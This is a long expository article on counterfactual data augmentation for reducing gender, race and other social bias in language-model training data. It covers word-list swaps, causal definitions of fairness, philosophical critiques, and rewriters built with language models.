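# Counterfactual text written by language models to reduce bias in training data

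## Why training text is rewritten, and where word lists fail

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) is a technique for reducing social bias in language technology by changing the text a model learns from. Researchers take sentences that mention one demographic group, produce versions that mention another, and train the model on the new versions, either in place of the originals or alongside them. For example, they might turn "She is a nurse" into "He is a nurse". The new version is called a counterfactual text, and it should differ from the original only in the group it mentions. Early work produced these texts by word-list substitution, which replaces each listed word with its partner ("he" with "she", "king" with "queen"). Later work uses a language model, called the rewriter, which is separate from the model trained on the result.

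Training text is rewritten because ordinary text is unbalanced. Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, cite an estimate that 70% of the gendered sentences in Wikipedia refer to men. They also note that "he" and "him" appeared five and a half times as often as "she" and "her" in the training data of PaLM, a large language model from Google.

### How a model picks up the skew

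In an invented set of 200 résumés, 100 have the task label "hired" and 100 have the task label "rejected". The task label is the answer a classifier must learn to predict. Gender is the attribute, the demographic property at issue, and its values (here men and women) are the groups. Of the hired résumés, 90 use "he" and 10 use "she", while the rejected ones split evenly. As a result, 64% of the 140 "he" résumés are labeled "hired", compared with 17% of the 60 "she" résumés. The pronoun has no bearing on whether someone can do the job, but it predicts the label, so the classifier will use it.

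A language model learns to predict the next word rather than a label, and it picks up the same kind of link from which words occur together. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a model assigns "doctor" a probability about 5% higher after "He is a" than after "She is a", while "nurse" is slightly more likely after "She is a". The gaps are small, but they match gender stereotypes.

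Word counts in the training data do not fully explain a current model's gender bias. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) studied OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. In the examples that teach it to follow instructions, most of the fifteen occupations they examined appear mainly as male. Yet when the trained model wrote about a worker of unstated gender, it chose women more often than US labour statistics would suggest, except in heavily male-dominated jobs. Despite this shift, the occupational stereotypes of the earlier, untuned model persisted. Rebalancing a corpus therefore addresses only one of several causes of bias.

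### Swapping words from a list

Lu and colleagues gave CDA its name and a general definition. Let D be a dataset of pairs (x, y), where x is a text and y its label, and let c be an intervention, a function that turns a text into its counterpart. The augmented dataset is

D ∪ {(c(x), y) : (x, y) ∈ D}

The method keeps every original text and adds a counterfactual copy with the same label. In the résumé example, each "he" résumé labeled "hired" now has a "she" copy that is also labeled "hired". Both pronouns then occur 100 times in each class, so neither predicts the label.

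Their simplest choice of c, the naive intervention, swaps every word in the text that appears in a hand-picked list of more than a hundred pairs, such as actor and actress, widower and widow, and wizard and witch. This quickly produces errors, so they added two corrections and named the result the grammar intervention. First, it uses part-of-speech tags, which mark the grammatical role of each word, to decide whether "her" should become "him", as in "I saw her", or "his", as in "her coat". Second, it leaves a gendered word unchanged whenever that word refers to the same person as a proper noun, because changing "Queen Elizabeth" to "King Elizabeth" makes no sense.

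The corrected version reads better but removes less bias. Lu and colleagues trained a small language model on 36,718 sentences, of which about 7,579 contained a gendered word. The naive swap cut their measure of occupational bias by 85% and the corrected version, the grammar intervention, cut it by 46%. Neither much reduced the model's ability to predict text. Part of the difference arises because they also used the naive swap to build the bias test. The exemption for proper nouns probably matters too, because the sentences came from Wikipedia, which names many people.

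### Swapping names

Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *It's All in the Name* that this exemption can even make bias worse. Their example is a text about Tom that includes the sentence "He is a successful and powerful executive". Because "He" refers to Tom, the rule leaves it unchanged, and adding the copy to the corpus doubles the number of sentences that link "he" to "executive".

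To fix this, they also swapped first names. They took the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender from US Social Security records and matched them by how common each name is and how strongly it is associated with one gender. Matching on frequency alone could pair Taylor, which is used for both men and women, with John, and a man called Taylor would then become John with female pronouns. Matching on gender alone could pair James with Sybil, which is so rare that after the swap it would occur almost entirely in sentences that were once about James and would take on the old male associations. Names that are also ordinary words (Rose, Mark) need a further program that recognises when a word is a name.

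In the same paper, Hall Maudslay and colleagues also objected to doubling the corpus, because it makes nearly every word count even and leaves the vocabulary too small for the length of the text. Instead, they swapped each document with probability one half and otherwise kept the original. They swapped whole documents so that no one's gender changes partway through a story.

They tested this on word embeddings, the lists of numbers a program uses to represent word meanings. With names included, formerly gendered words clustered together 49% less on average. A classifier trained on the Wikipedia embeddings could still recover the old gender of 88.9% of those words, so much of the association had survived.

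### One-sided and two-sided augmentation

There are thus several ways to use a counterfactual once it exists. Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, distinguished one-sided augmentation, which trains on the counterfactual in place of the original, from two-sided augmentation, which trains on both. The distinction is still in use, for instance in Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*. Applied to the 200 résumés, the options come out like this:

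| Training text | Hired (he / she) | Rejected (he / she) | Share of "he" résumés hired | Share of "she" résumés hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 / 10 | 50 / 50 | 64% | 17% |
| One-sided | 10 / 90 | 50 / 50 | 17% | 64% |
| Two-sided | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 50% | 50% |
| Coin toss per résumé, on average | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50% | 50% |

One-sided augmentation reverses the original skew. This would make little sense for a classifier trained from scratch, but it makes more sense for a model already trained on the original text. Webster and colleagues used it this way, as extra training for finished models. It shifted the associations further than two-sided training did, but sometimes too far, so that professions became associated with the opposite gender.

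### Where the rules break

The even split in the table holds only if every swap is complete and correct. Even the word "her" can cause errors, because it can correspond to either "him" or "his". Qian and colleagues ran two rule-based tools on a sentence in which a woman bends over "to kiss her friends cheek". One tool produced "him friends cheek", and the other changed nothing.

Words missing from the list leave a text half converted. Tokpo and Calders (2024), in *FairFlow*, applied the name-swapping method to online biographies and got "Anthony discovered his passion for programming after teaching herself some Python", because the list lacked "herself". A list can also omit whole categories of words. Webster and colleagues used a list without first names, then measured gender associations in BERT, a widely used language model, by counting the gender-linked words it supplied to fill a blank.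 The score fell from 1.0 to 0.1 for nouns such as "poetess", but only from 3.4 to 3.1 for first names.

Some clues to gender are not gendered words. In *Matriarchy Classics*, Draelos (2026) uses rules to swap the gender of every character in whole novels, including *The Great Gatsby*, where a man has shaving lather on his cheekbone. No sensible word list would include "cheekbone", so Draelos changed it to "ankle" by hand.

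Word lists also fail on words with two senses. In the biographies used by Tokpo and Calders, a woman's "Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" became a man's "Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". Some lists for race leave out "black" and "white" because they usually refer to colours. Draelos swaps "Count" and "Miss" only when they are capitalised, which avoids "I countess the apples" but addresses only those two words.

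A word pair can also be a bad choice in itself. Lu and colleagues' list turns "manager" into "manageress", and Hall Maudslay and colleagues objected that this reinforces a male reading of "manager", which has become neutral. They added that "uterus" has no counterpart and that a list of pairs leaves out non-binary people. "Manageress" still appeared five years later in the word list of *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024).

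Word pairs work even less well for attributes with more than two groups. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) describes a system in which a language model picks the replacement from a set of candidates. One example in the model's instructions starts from "The Christians gathered for worship" and offers eighteen Buddhist terms, all singular. The recommended choice is "Buddhist", which changes the plural subject to a singular one: "The Buddhist gathered for worship".

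All these examples are in English, which is an easy case. In Spanish, changing "el ingeniero alemán es muy experto" (the German engineer is very skilled) to "la ingeniera alemana es muy experta" changes the article, the noun and both adjectives. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019) presents a procedure that parses the sentence, changes the gender of one noun, infers which other words must change to agree with it, and writes those words in their new forms. For the third step, which is the hard one, a probabilistic model scores each pair of grammatically connected words by how well their genders agree, adds a preference for leaving words as they are, and selects the best-scoring combination of genders for the whole sentence.

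In their comparison, a model trained on the original Spanish text gave "el ingeniero bueno" (the good engineer, male) about 41 times the probability of the feminine "la ingeniera buena". After plain swapping the ratio was no better, at about 47, and the model gave the ungrammatical "el ingeniera bueno" twice the probability of the correct masculine phrase. With the four-step procedure the ratio fell to about 7. Across Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian, the procedure reduced measured stereotyping by a factor of 2.5 on average. But it found only 74% of the words that needed a new gender in Spanish and 62% in Hebrew. In "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and writer), it could change the engineer and leave the writer male, because it could not detect that both nouns refer to the same person.

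Language models now routinely get this kind of agreement right, at least for the common genders. *GRUFF* (2026), a study of German, reports near-perfect agreement for traditional pronouns, but near-zero agreement for newer gender-neutral pronouns such as "xier" unless the pronoun had already appeared in the context.

### What a generating model adds, and what it gives up

A model that rewrites the whole sentence can make several edits that are consistent with each other. Tokpo and Calders compared methods on a biography of a woman who won "Miss Ukraine-Earth" and later appears among the world's "most beautiful" girls. The word-list method turned her into a man who won Miss Ukraine-Earth and was one of the most beautiful boys. It named him Joe in one sentence and Gilbert in the next, because the source spelled the woman's name in two ways. ChatGPT wrote "Mr. Ukraine-Earth" and "most handsome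 guys", and used the name Christian both times.

A model can also change one person and leave the others alone. In a passage about Queen Victoria quarrelling with her mother, the rewriter that Qian and colleagues trained changed Victoria to King Victor, with matching nouns and pronouns, but kept the mother. A plain word list would have changed the mother to a father too. Some of a model's wordings also sound more natural. Parihar and colleagues argue that this matters because plain swaps drift away from ordinary text and so damage the language ability of a model trained on them. Their method swaps the words by rule and then has a language model rephrase the sentence with more context.

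But "more context" means content that the source did not have. Even the rewritten King Victor passage changes "sympathised" to "sympathized", a harmless edit that no gender list would have made. In the beauty-contest biography, a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, changed Miss Earth to "Mister Hero". A rule changes only the words it lists, so Draelos can guarantee that every other word of a novel is untouched and that the remaining errors are omissions. Draelos read all of *The Great Gatsby* after the swap and found few omissions, with about 38 of 3,407 sentences needing editing by hand.

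A language model that rewrites text can change words it should leave alone and miss words it should change. In July 2026, Draelos asked ChatGPT to swap only the gendered words in the opening of the same novel. It changed the sex of the narrator's dog but did not change "a Finnish woman", who cooks the narrator's breakfast. Draelos attributes the missed word to a stereotype about who cooks. One example cannot establish that or give an error rate, but it shows that a current model can miss a plain word that any word list would have caught.

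Without that guarantee, someone has to check the rewrites for three properties. Semantic fidelity is the degree to which a rewrite keeps the meaning of its source apart from the changed attribute. Label preservation means that the source's task label, which the CDA formula copies automatically, is still correct for the rewrite. Bias safety means that the rewrites add no stereotype, hostility or caricature, either in a single text or across the whole set.

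## What makes a text a counterfactual

Before anyone can check a rewrite, they have to decide which parts of the source should have changed. Take a line from an invented CV with the task label "hired": "Mary Evans studied chemistry at Wellesley College, took three years out to raise her children, and now leads a team of six." Wellesley is a women's college, so its name reveals Mary's gender almost as clearly as "her" does. The career break is only a hint, since some fathers take one too. Depending on the rule, the male version comes out differently:

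| What changes | Result |
|---|---|
| Only the words that name the group | Mark Evans studied chemistry at Wellesley College, took three years out to raise his children, and now leads a team of six. |
| Every reference to the group, direct or indirect | Mark Evans studied chemistry at Amherst College, took three years out to raise his children, and now leads a team of six. |
| Everything that would have differed if Mary had been a man | Mark Evans studied chemistry at Amherst College and now leads a team of nine. |

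If a rewrite changes only the words that name the candidate's gender, the CV can describe a man at a women's college, and a classifier can still infer the original gender from the college. Changing everything that would have differed requires guesswork, since nobody knows whether three more years at work would have brought three more staff. It also changes the candidate's qualifications, while counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) keeps the original label. If an employer had rejected Mary for lack of experience, Mark's CV would also be labelled "rejected" despite his three extra years, and the classifier would learn that experience counts for little.

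CDA therefore aims for the version that changes every reference to the group and nothing else. To put this exactly, let x be a source text that refers to group a and has the label y. A text x′ is a label-preserving counterfactual of x for group b if:

1. every explicit or implicit reference to a in x has become a reference to b in x′;
2. x′ says the same as x in every other respect;
3. y is the correct label for x′.

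Real rewrites often fail to meet one of these conditions. The looser term "counterfactual text" includes those rewrites too, because it requires only that the group changes and that the rest is meant to stay the same. People can also disagree about what counts as an implicit reference. The career break stays in this example because it is part of Mary's work history as well as a hint at her gender, but someone else could reasonably treat it as an implicit reference and change it.

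### Edits that change the label

Researchers also use the word "counterfactual" for nearly the opposite kind of edit. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to revise film reviews so that the opposite sentiment label applied. The workers had to keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One worker changed the "worst ever scenes" in a sports film to the "wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from three stars to eight.

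In these pairs the film stays the same and the label flips, so a classifier can learn which words indicate the label. CDA pairs change the group but keep the label, which can teach the classifier that the words for the group don't indicate it. Both kinds of pair can break a misleading link between words and labels. A neural classifier that Kaushik and colleagues trained on original reviews scored 79.3% on other originals but only 55.7% on revised ones. After training on both original and revised reviews, it scored 81.7% on originals and 92.0% on revised ones, and a film's genre no longer predicted the sentiment.

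People told to change a text as little as possible can still make different edits. When two workers revised the same review, the places they edited overlapped by only about 26% on average, and by 16% in the longest reviews. The choice of which words to edit also affects how useful the data is. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) uses a simplified mathematical model to explain why label-flipping data can help less than expected: several features of a text may indicate the label, and editors who rely on simple patterns change only a few of them.

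A counterfactual can also involve large edits. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated "loose" counterfactuals, which flip the sentiment of a review with larger and more natural changes. In some settings, these improved a sentiment classifier more than hand-written edits did. Label-preserving counterfactuals can also change many words, since the definition only restricts the content of the rewrite.

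### Paraphrases and neutral text

A free paraphrase changes the wording but not the group. "Mary Evans, a Wellesley chemist, heads a team of six after three years at home with her children" keeps the meaning and the label, but it only adds another example of a hired woman to the data. If the paraphrase also changes the group, the rewriter's style can become a new clue to gender. This would happen if most of the CVs about men came from the rewriter and most of those about women came from people.

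Neutralising a text removes the clues to a group without substituting another group. Barker and Kazakov (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in Text Classification via Prompt-Based Text Transformation*, tested this on Tripadvisor reviews of Disneyland parks. The attribute was the home country of the reviewer, not of a person in the text. They took 10,000 reviews from ten countries, cut each to 100 words, and removed named entities such as places. They then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the reviews in four styles. For the neutral style, they told it to remove "author nationality cues" and avoid idioms and slang. For the British style, they asked it to make the text sound as if an Englishman had written it.

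For each version, they trained one classifier to guess the reviewer's country and another to guess the star rating. The figures here are for the more accurate of their two country classifiers:

| Version of the reviews | Country guessed correctly | Star rating guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.5% | 56.3% |
| Named entities removed | 47.5% | 56.4% |
| Simple English | 39.2% | 57.9% |
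| Neutral English | 32.9% | 56.6% |
| British English | 35.6% | 56.8% |
| Formal English | 36.9% | 57.8% |

Always guessing one of the two largest countries would be right 25% of the time, so even the neutral version contained some information about the country. Part of the fall probably comes from length, because every prompt limited the rewrite to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). But length alone does not explain why the neutral version did better than the simple English one, which had the same limit.

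As intended, simplification removed most uses of "queue", a clue that had appeared in about 13% of the British reviews and 1% of the American ones. But "Matterhorn", a ride at the Californian park, became more useful to the country classifier, and the formal rewrites reintroduced hints of Paris after the earlier step had deleted the name.

The steady star ratings are weaker evidence that the meaning survived, because a rating depends mostly on tone, and a rewrite can lose many details of a visit without changing the rating. In Barker and Kazakov's example, "The park was awesome and we can not wait to go back" becomes "It was awesome. Excited to return."

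Even a perfect neutral rewrite can only remove the information that identifies a group to a classifier. Unlike a counterfactual, it cannot add mentions of groups that rarely appear in the corpus.

### The causal meaning

In causal inference, a counterfactual describes what would have happened if one fact had been different, including everything that depends on that fact. This is the rule that gave Mark a larger team. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, built a definition of fairness on it: a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. In symbols,

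P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every other group a′. Here Ŷ is the prediction, A is the protected attribute, X is everything else on record about the person, and U stands for background factors that nothing else in the model causes. The subscript A←a′ means "with A set to a′".

Their example is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group prefer red cars as well, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. To put simple numbers on this, let A be 1 for that group and 0 for everyone else, let U be aggression, and let the liking for red cars be X = A + U. For a driver with A = 1 and X = 3, the calculation has three steps:

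1. Abduction: work out the background factor from the record. Since 3 = 1 + U, U is 2.
2. Action: set A to 0.
3. Prediction: recalculate what depends on A. X is now 0 + 2 = 2.

So the same driver would have liked red cars less if they had been in the other group. Changing only the group in the driver's file would give A = 0 and X = 3, which in this model describes a more aggressive person, with U = 3.

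The two kinds of counterfactual can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether a policy is fair. An insurer that charges by aggression treats the driver and the causal counterfactual alike but charges more for the edited file. If the insurer instead ignores race and charges by car colour, it treats the original and edited files alike but overcharges the group that likes red cars. Kusner and colleagues call this second policy "fairness through unawareness" and reject it for this reason. CDA pushes a classifier towards the same policy whenever the rewrites leave clues like car colour in place.

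The career break in Mary's CV corresponds to the red car. Suppose that career breaks don't predict how well people work. A classifier trained on Mary and Mark as a pair could still give both of them lower scores for the break, and most of the real applicants it penalized this way would be women.

The causal definition avoids this problem, but it requires a model of what causes what. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions behind such a model generally can't be fully tested, even with experiments. Their two predictors that met the definition were also slightly less accurate at predicting the first-year grades of 21,790 US law students. Their average errors were 0.918 and 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a predictor that used all the data and 0.894 for one that left out race and sex.

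For text, one way to deal with the missing causal model is to invent the world that the texts describe. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) does this for CV-style personal statements, among other texts. In its invented world, gender affects a candidate's rating only through factors such as education and work experience. To make a counterfactual, the researchers change the gender, recalculate whatever depends on it, and have GPT-4o write a new statement from the same outline and personal background.

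Toker and colleagues then tested whether a language model could produce a good substitute by editing the original statement when told which other facts to hold fixed and which to let vary. They used the edits to estimate how strongly each change, for example in gender or education, affects a classifier's decision. On the CVs, the edits scored 0.52 out of 1 for ranking these effects correctly, while a method that looks up similar existing statements scored 0.72. Model edits had beaten such look-up methods on an older set of restaurant reviews, for which people had written the counterfactuals by hand. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models imitate how people edit a text, which may not match how the facts in it depend on each other. A natural-sounding rewrite is therefore poor evidence of what would really have been different.

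### Keeping tokens or keeping meaning

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) requires a clear idea of what should stay the same, but not knowledge of what would have been different. One very literal approach builds the counterfactual at the level of tokens. A language model scores every possible next token, adds some randomness to the scores, and picks the token with the highest total. The token-level method changes the model or its prompt, then generates the text again using randomness consistent with the original choices.

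*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this can go wrong. A model playing a text adventure picks option 2, hiding from a bear. In the changed scene there is a lion, and option 2 now means facing it. The token-level method makes "2" more likely, so the model is more likely to act recklessly even though its original choice was cautious.

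Their alternative holds a category of meaning constant, such as "cautious" or "journalist". It works out how that category carries over to the changed situation, then favours outputs that fit it. To test this, they had GPT-2 XL, an early and fairly weak language model, continue 250 biographies, then altered its internal workings so that it wrote about women instead of men. The person's most likely profession changed in 40% of cases with the token-level method and in 4% with theirs. The 4% figure is low partly because the classifier that recognised the professions also helped select the texts. When a language model chose the categories, the rates were 38% and 12%.

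One of their biographies is about a male journalist from New Jersey who founded a news website and co-founded a think tank. The token-level version makes him a woman with a law degree, whom the classifier labels an attorney. The meaning-level version describes a female journalist from New Jersey, but it drops the website and the think tank and gives her a new career in public broadcasting. That may be good enough if the task label is the person's profession, but it is not a counterfactual text in the CDA sense, because most of the other content has changed. CDA needs something between these extremes that may change the wording but keeps the other facts.

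### The case for CDA and its weakest premise

The reasoning behind CDA for classifiers comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. It is possible to change the group in a text and leave everything else alone.
2. The correct label does not depend on the group.
3. Therefore, training a model on both versions with the same label removes an unwanted dependence on the group.

If the CVs of Mary and Mark have the same correct label, a classifier that labels them differently must be wrong about one of them, and training penalises that error. Training reliably discourages such differences only for the kinds of change that appear in the training pairs. The assumption that both CVs have the same correct label is reasonable in most cases, but there are exceptions, such as applications for a scholarship open only to women.

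The first premise is more controversial. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that it rests on a misunderstanding of what a social group is. They distinguish causes from constituents. Throwing a rock can cause a window to break, and the throw and the break are separate events. Belief in the Pope's infallibility is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, rather than a separate effect of it. Changing someone's religion from Catholic to Jewish while holding that belief fixed would therefore not isolate the effect of religion.

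Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about sex, using a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones, but the gap vanished within departments. Women had applied more often to the competitive departments, which lowered their overall acceptance rate. A causal analysis can treat the choice of department as an effect of sex and hold it fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that such patterns, such as "math is a male-y thing", are part of what sex means in society. Without them, they say, sex would be like having attached earlobes. Rejecting someone for their earlobes may be irrational or unkind, but it lacks the particular wrong that people call discrimination.

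Keeping the words of a text fixed may not keep its meaning fixed. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Black candidate called Jamal who studied at Howard University, a historically Black institution. If the candidate becomes white but the name and degree stay the same, those details suggest something different to the reader. An employer may likewise view Mark's career break differently from Mary's.

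Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, add that changing a person's race assumes an answer to what race is. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a product of history and power, nobody can change it independently of them. The remaining option is that race is a biological trait, a view they call scientifically outdated. They also point out that "the same person, but of another race" depends on which imagined worlds count as most similar to ours, which people can judge in many ways. They do not rule out counterfactuals, but they want designers to state and justify these choices.

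Supporters of CDA can reply that the method makes no claim about other worlds. Both CVs exist as texts, whether or not Mary could have been Mark, and an employer can require a classifier to treat them alike. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) formally defines this kind of requirement. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to a property Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′, where X(z) is the input with Z set to z. For instance, a sentiment classifier should give "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food" the same score.

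Experiments on human employers already work this way. Mossé and colleagues describe one in which researchers randomly assigned white-sounding or Black-sounding names to résumés, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. The result is informative even if nobody agrees on what race is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that such changes are easy to make for an individual. For example, one can tell an employer that a candidate is Catholic but rejects papal infallibility, and see what the employer does. But they object to interpreting the result as the effect of religion alone.

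I find this reply convincing as a defence of the technique, but it gives up a good deal.

When a classifier gives the same answer to two texts that differ only in certain words, the result supports the claim that those words make no difference to the answer. It doesn't support the broader claim that the classifier would have treated the same person equally in another group, because the classifier could still mark people down for career breaks.

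Veitch and colleagues define X(z) as the input we would have seen if Z had taken a different value and all else had stayed the same, which relies on the disputed first premise. To avoid that premise, CDA has to replace X(z) with whatever the rewriter produces under a stated rule, so the result depends on that rule. Veitch and colleagues also leave the analyst to judge which associations are spurious in a given application. Whether invariance helps a model on new data depends partly on whether the text influences the label, as when readers vote on how helpful a review is, or the label influences the text, as when a reviewer's opinion of a film shapes what they write.

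Mossé and colleagues consider signals or perceptions of race inadequate substitutes for race itself. They propose treating race as a summary of more specific features, much as "red" summarises crimson and scarlet. Changing someone's race then means changing those features, which the researcher has to specify. A rewriter's instructions could include a list of them. For gender, a team would have to decide whether to list career breaks, and two teams that disagreed would produce different counterfactuals from Mary's CV.

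## How language models are made to rewrite a text for another group

After deciding what counts as a reference to a group, a team needs a way to make a model follow that decision. It can train a rewriter on example pairs, write instructions for a general-purpose model, or have a rule system make most of the changes and use a model only for particular choices. The methods differ most in how they keep the output close to its source, since a language model can easily produce fluent text with a different meaning.

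### Training a rewriter on human examples

Qian and colleagues trained their rewriter, the perturber, on PANDA, a collection of 98,583 pairs of texts. In each pair, a person had rewritten the source text to refer to a different group. PANDA covers gender, race or ethnicity, and age, and 70% of the rewrites change gender. The sources came from Wikipedia, books, film reviews and several standard test sets for language models.

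Many texts mention no group at all, so the researchers first scored each text by how much demographic content it was likely to have:

perturbability(s) = (m₀ · NER(s) + m₁ · |s ∩ D|) / |s|

NER(s) is the number of names of people, places and so on that a program finds in the text s. |s ∩ D| is the number of its words that are on a list of 785 demographic terms, and |s| is the length of the text. The weights m₀ and m₁ set how much each count affects the score. Many high-scoring texts still had nothing to change, but Qian and colleagues accepted this because people would inspect the texts later.

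Over five months, 524 crowd workers processed the selected texts in three stages. In the first, they marked the words that refer to a group, and in the last, they rewrote the text for a new group. Harder texts, such as long Wikipedia passages, went to 163 workers with a good record. Four experts checked 300 of the results and found them relatively good.

Different workers also agreed on 95% of tokens, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because it includes tokens that both left unchanged. If one token in ten needs changing, two workers who disagree about half of the changes still agree on 95% of tokens.

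The perturber receives a word from the text, the target group, and then the text. For Mary Evans's CV, the input could be "her", then "man", then the whole line. The model learns P(s̃ | s, w, a), the probability of a rewrite s̃ given the text s, the chosen word w and the target group a. It is a 406-million-parameter version of BART, an older language model that turns one text into another. It always writes the most probable next token, so the same input gives the same output.

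The human rewrites in the training pairs consist mostly of words copied from the source text, so the perturber learns to copy everything that does not depend on the chosen person. Its perplexity on held-out pairs was 1.06. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word, so a value of 1 would mean complete certainty.

This copying can leave small errors. In one example, the perturber changed "A black Austin Powers" to "A Asian Austin Powers", where the human wrote "An". But the perturber can also be more thorough than a person. Another source text is narrated by a child who will soon be eleven and can "rival most boys my age". To make the narrator a young adult, the human changed the age to eighteen but kept "boys", while the perturber wrote "twenty" and "men".

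To rewrite a whole corpus, Qian and colleagues make one change per text:

1. Find every word in the text that is on the list of demographic terms.
2. For each of these words, list the other groups it could refer to.
3. Pick one combination of word and target group at random, with equal chances for all.
4. Run the perturber once and put the result in the new corpus in place of the source.

The target groups for gender are man, woman, and non-binary or unspecified. If the list for the CV contains "Mary" and "her", there are four combinations of a listed word and a different target group, and two of them turn Mary into a man. The procedure is more likely to change people whom a text mentions often. In a story that refers to a woman nine times and a man once, it changes the woman's gender in 90% of cases.

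The rewrite changes only references to the chosen person, which prevents some errors but leaves other references in place. Tokpo and Calders give the example of a commander called Torii, who pledges that "he and his men" will fight, which becomes "she and her men". This is correct if the soldiers are meant to stay male, but it leaves part of the text's gender balance unchanged.

### Training a rewriter without human examples

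Human rewrites are expensive, and every new language needs its own set. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, therefore made training pairs by repairing the output of a word list:

1. Swap the gendered words and first names in a text by rule.
2. Use ELECTRA, a model trained to spot words that someone has replaced, to find words that look out of place, and blank them out. "The men are duchesses" becomes "The men are" followed by a gap.
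3. Have BART fill each gap with something that fits the surrounding words.
4. Use a gender classifier to discard texts that still read as the original gender.

They then trained another copy of BART to turn each source into its repaired counterpart. During training, a second, smaller network guesses the gender of the output. The total loss, the quantity that training reduces, has two parts:

Loss = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, X) − log P(ḡ | z̄)

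The first part is large when the rewriter gives a low probability to the words y of the repaired text, given the source X, so it keeps the rewriter near that text. The second is large when the gender network, working from a summary z̄ of the output, gives a low probability to the opposite gender ḡ. It therefore penalises the rewriter for leaving the gender unchanged, even where the training pair contains a mistake.

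A training signal normally can't pass back through the choice of a single word, because that choice is all-or-nothing. Tokpo and Calders avoid this problem by giving the gender network the rewriter's scores for all possible words instead of the finished text. They keep the gender network fixed while training the rewriter.

Gap-filling is the weak point. BART receives the damaged sentence but not the original, so it may insert a fluent word that changes the meaning. In "Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy", BART could fill the two gaps with "Bachelor" and "Masters" again, but nothing in the procedure requires it to. The second rewriter then learns from whatever BART inserted.

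FairFlow, the later system by Tokpo and Calders, also builds the word list automatically, starting from a single pair such as "she" and "he". A language model represents each occurrence of these two words as a list of numbers. A small classifier learns to tell the two sets apart, then finds other words in the corpus that it assigns to one set with high confidence.

To find partners for those words, FairFlow uses another network to convert each word's numbers into a form in which only the first few encode gender. It replaces those few with the average for the other gender, runs the network backwards, and picks the nearest word. If different occurrences of a word lead to different partners, it uses the most common one. FairFlow also adds pairs of first names, swaps and repairs the texts as before, and trains BART on the results.

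Most of the published pairs are sensible, such as heir and heiress or tenor and soprano, but the list also pairs "human" with "female" and "jesus" with "mary". The method pairs words based on how people use them, and that usage reflects some of the associations that CDA is meant to weaken. A person reading the list could remove such pairs in minutes, but FairFlow is designed to avoid that manual work.

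### Prompting a model and checking the result

Large general-purpose models can rewrite a text without special training, so the main task is to write good instructions and catch failures. *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (Karri and Mallireddy, 2025) describes a full procedure in which GPT-4 receives a sentence and a target group. Its instructions are to keep the meaning and the task label, change only signs of the group, add no facts, avoid stereotypes, and return one natural sentence.

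One published version of the prompt lets the model change names, pronouns and words that signal a culture. The other mentions only markers such as pronouns and names, and requires the model to keep words the label depends on. In the test task, the label records whether a sentence mentions "cash", so the rewrite has to keep that word.

GPT-4 answers each prompt twice, at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random the choice of words is. If p is a word's normal probability, its probability at temperature T is proportional to p^(1/T). At 0.7, probabilities of 80% and 20% for two options become about 88% and 12%. The model still sometimes chooses the less likely wording, so the two answers are different paraphrases, and either can drift from the source.

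Each paraphrase then has to pass a series of automatic checks:

1. **Form:** it is grammatical and not much longer than the source.
2. **Group:** it contains words for the target group, or a classifier assigns it to that group with a confidence of at least 0.75.
3. **Label:** the words that determine the label, or approved synonyms, are still there. Otherwise, a classifier must give the original label with a confidence of at least 0.75.
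4. **Safety:** detectors for toxic language and stereotypes find nothing.
5. **Variety:** it does not repeat another paraphrase almost word for word.

People check the label, fluency and stereotypes in about 5% of the accepted paraphrases. If they find too many errors, the team revises the prompt or the thresholds and regenerates the affected part.

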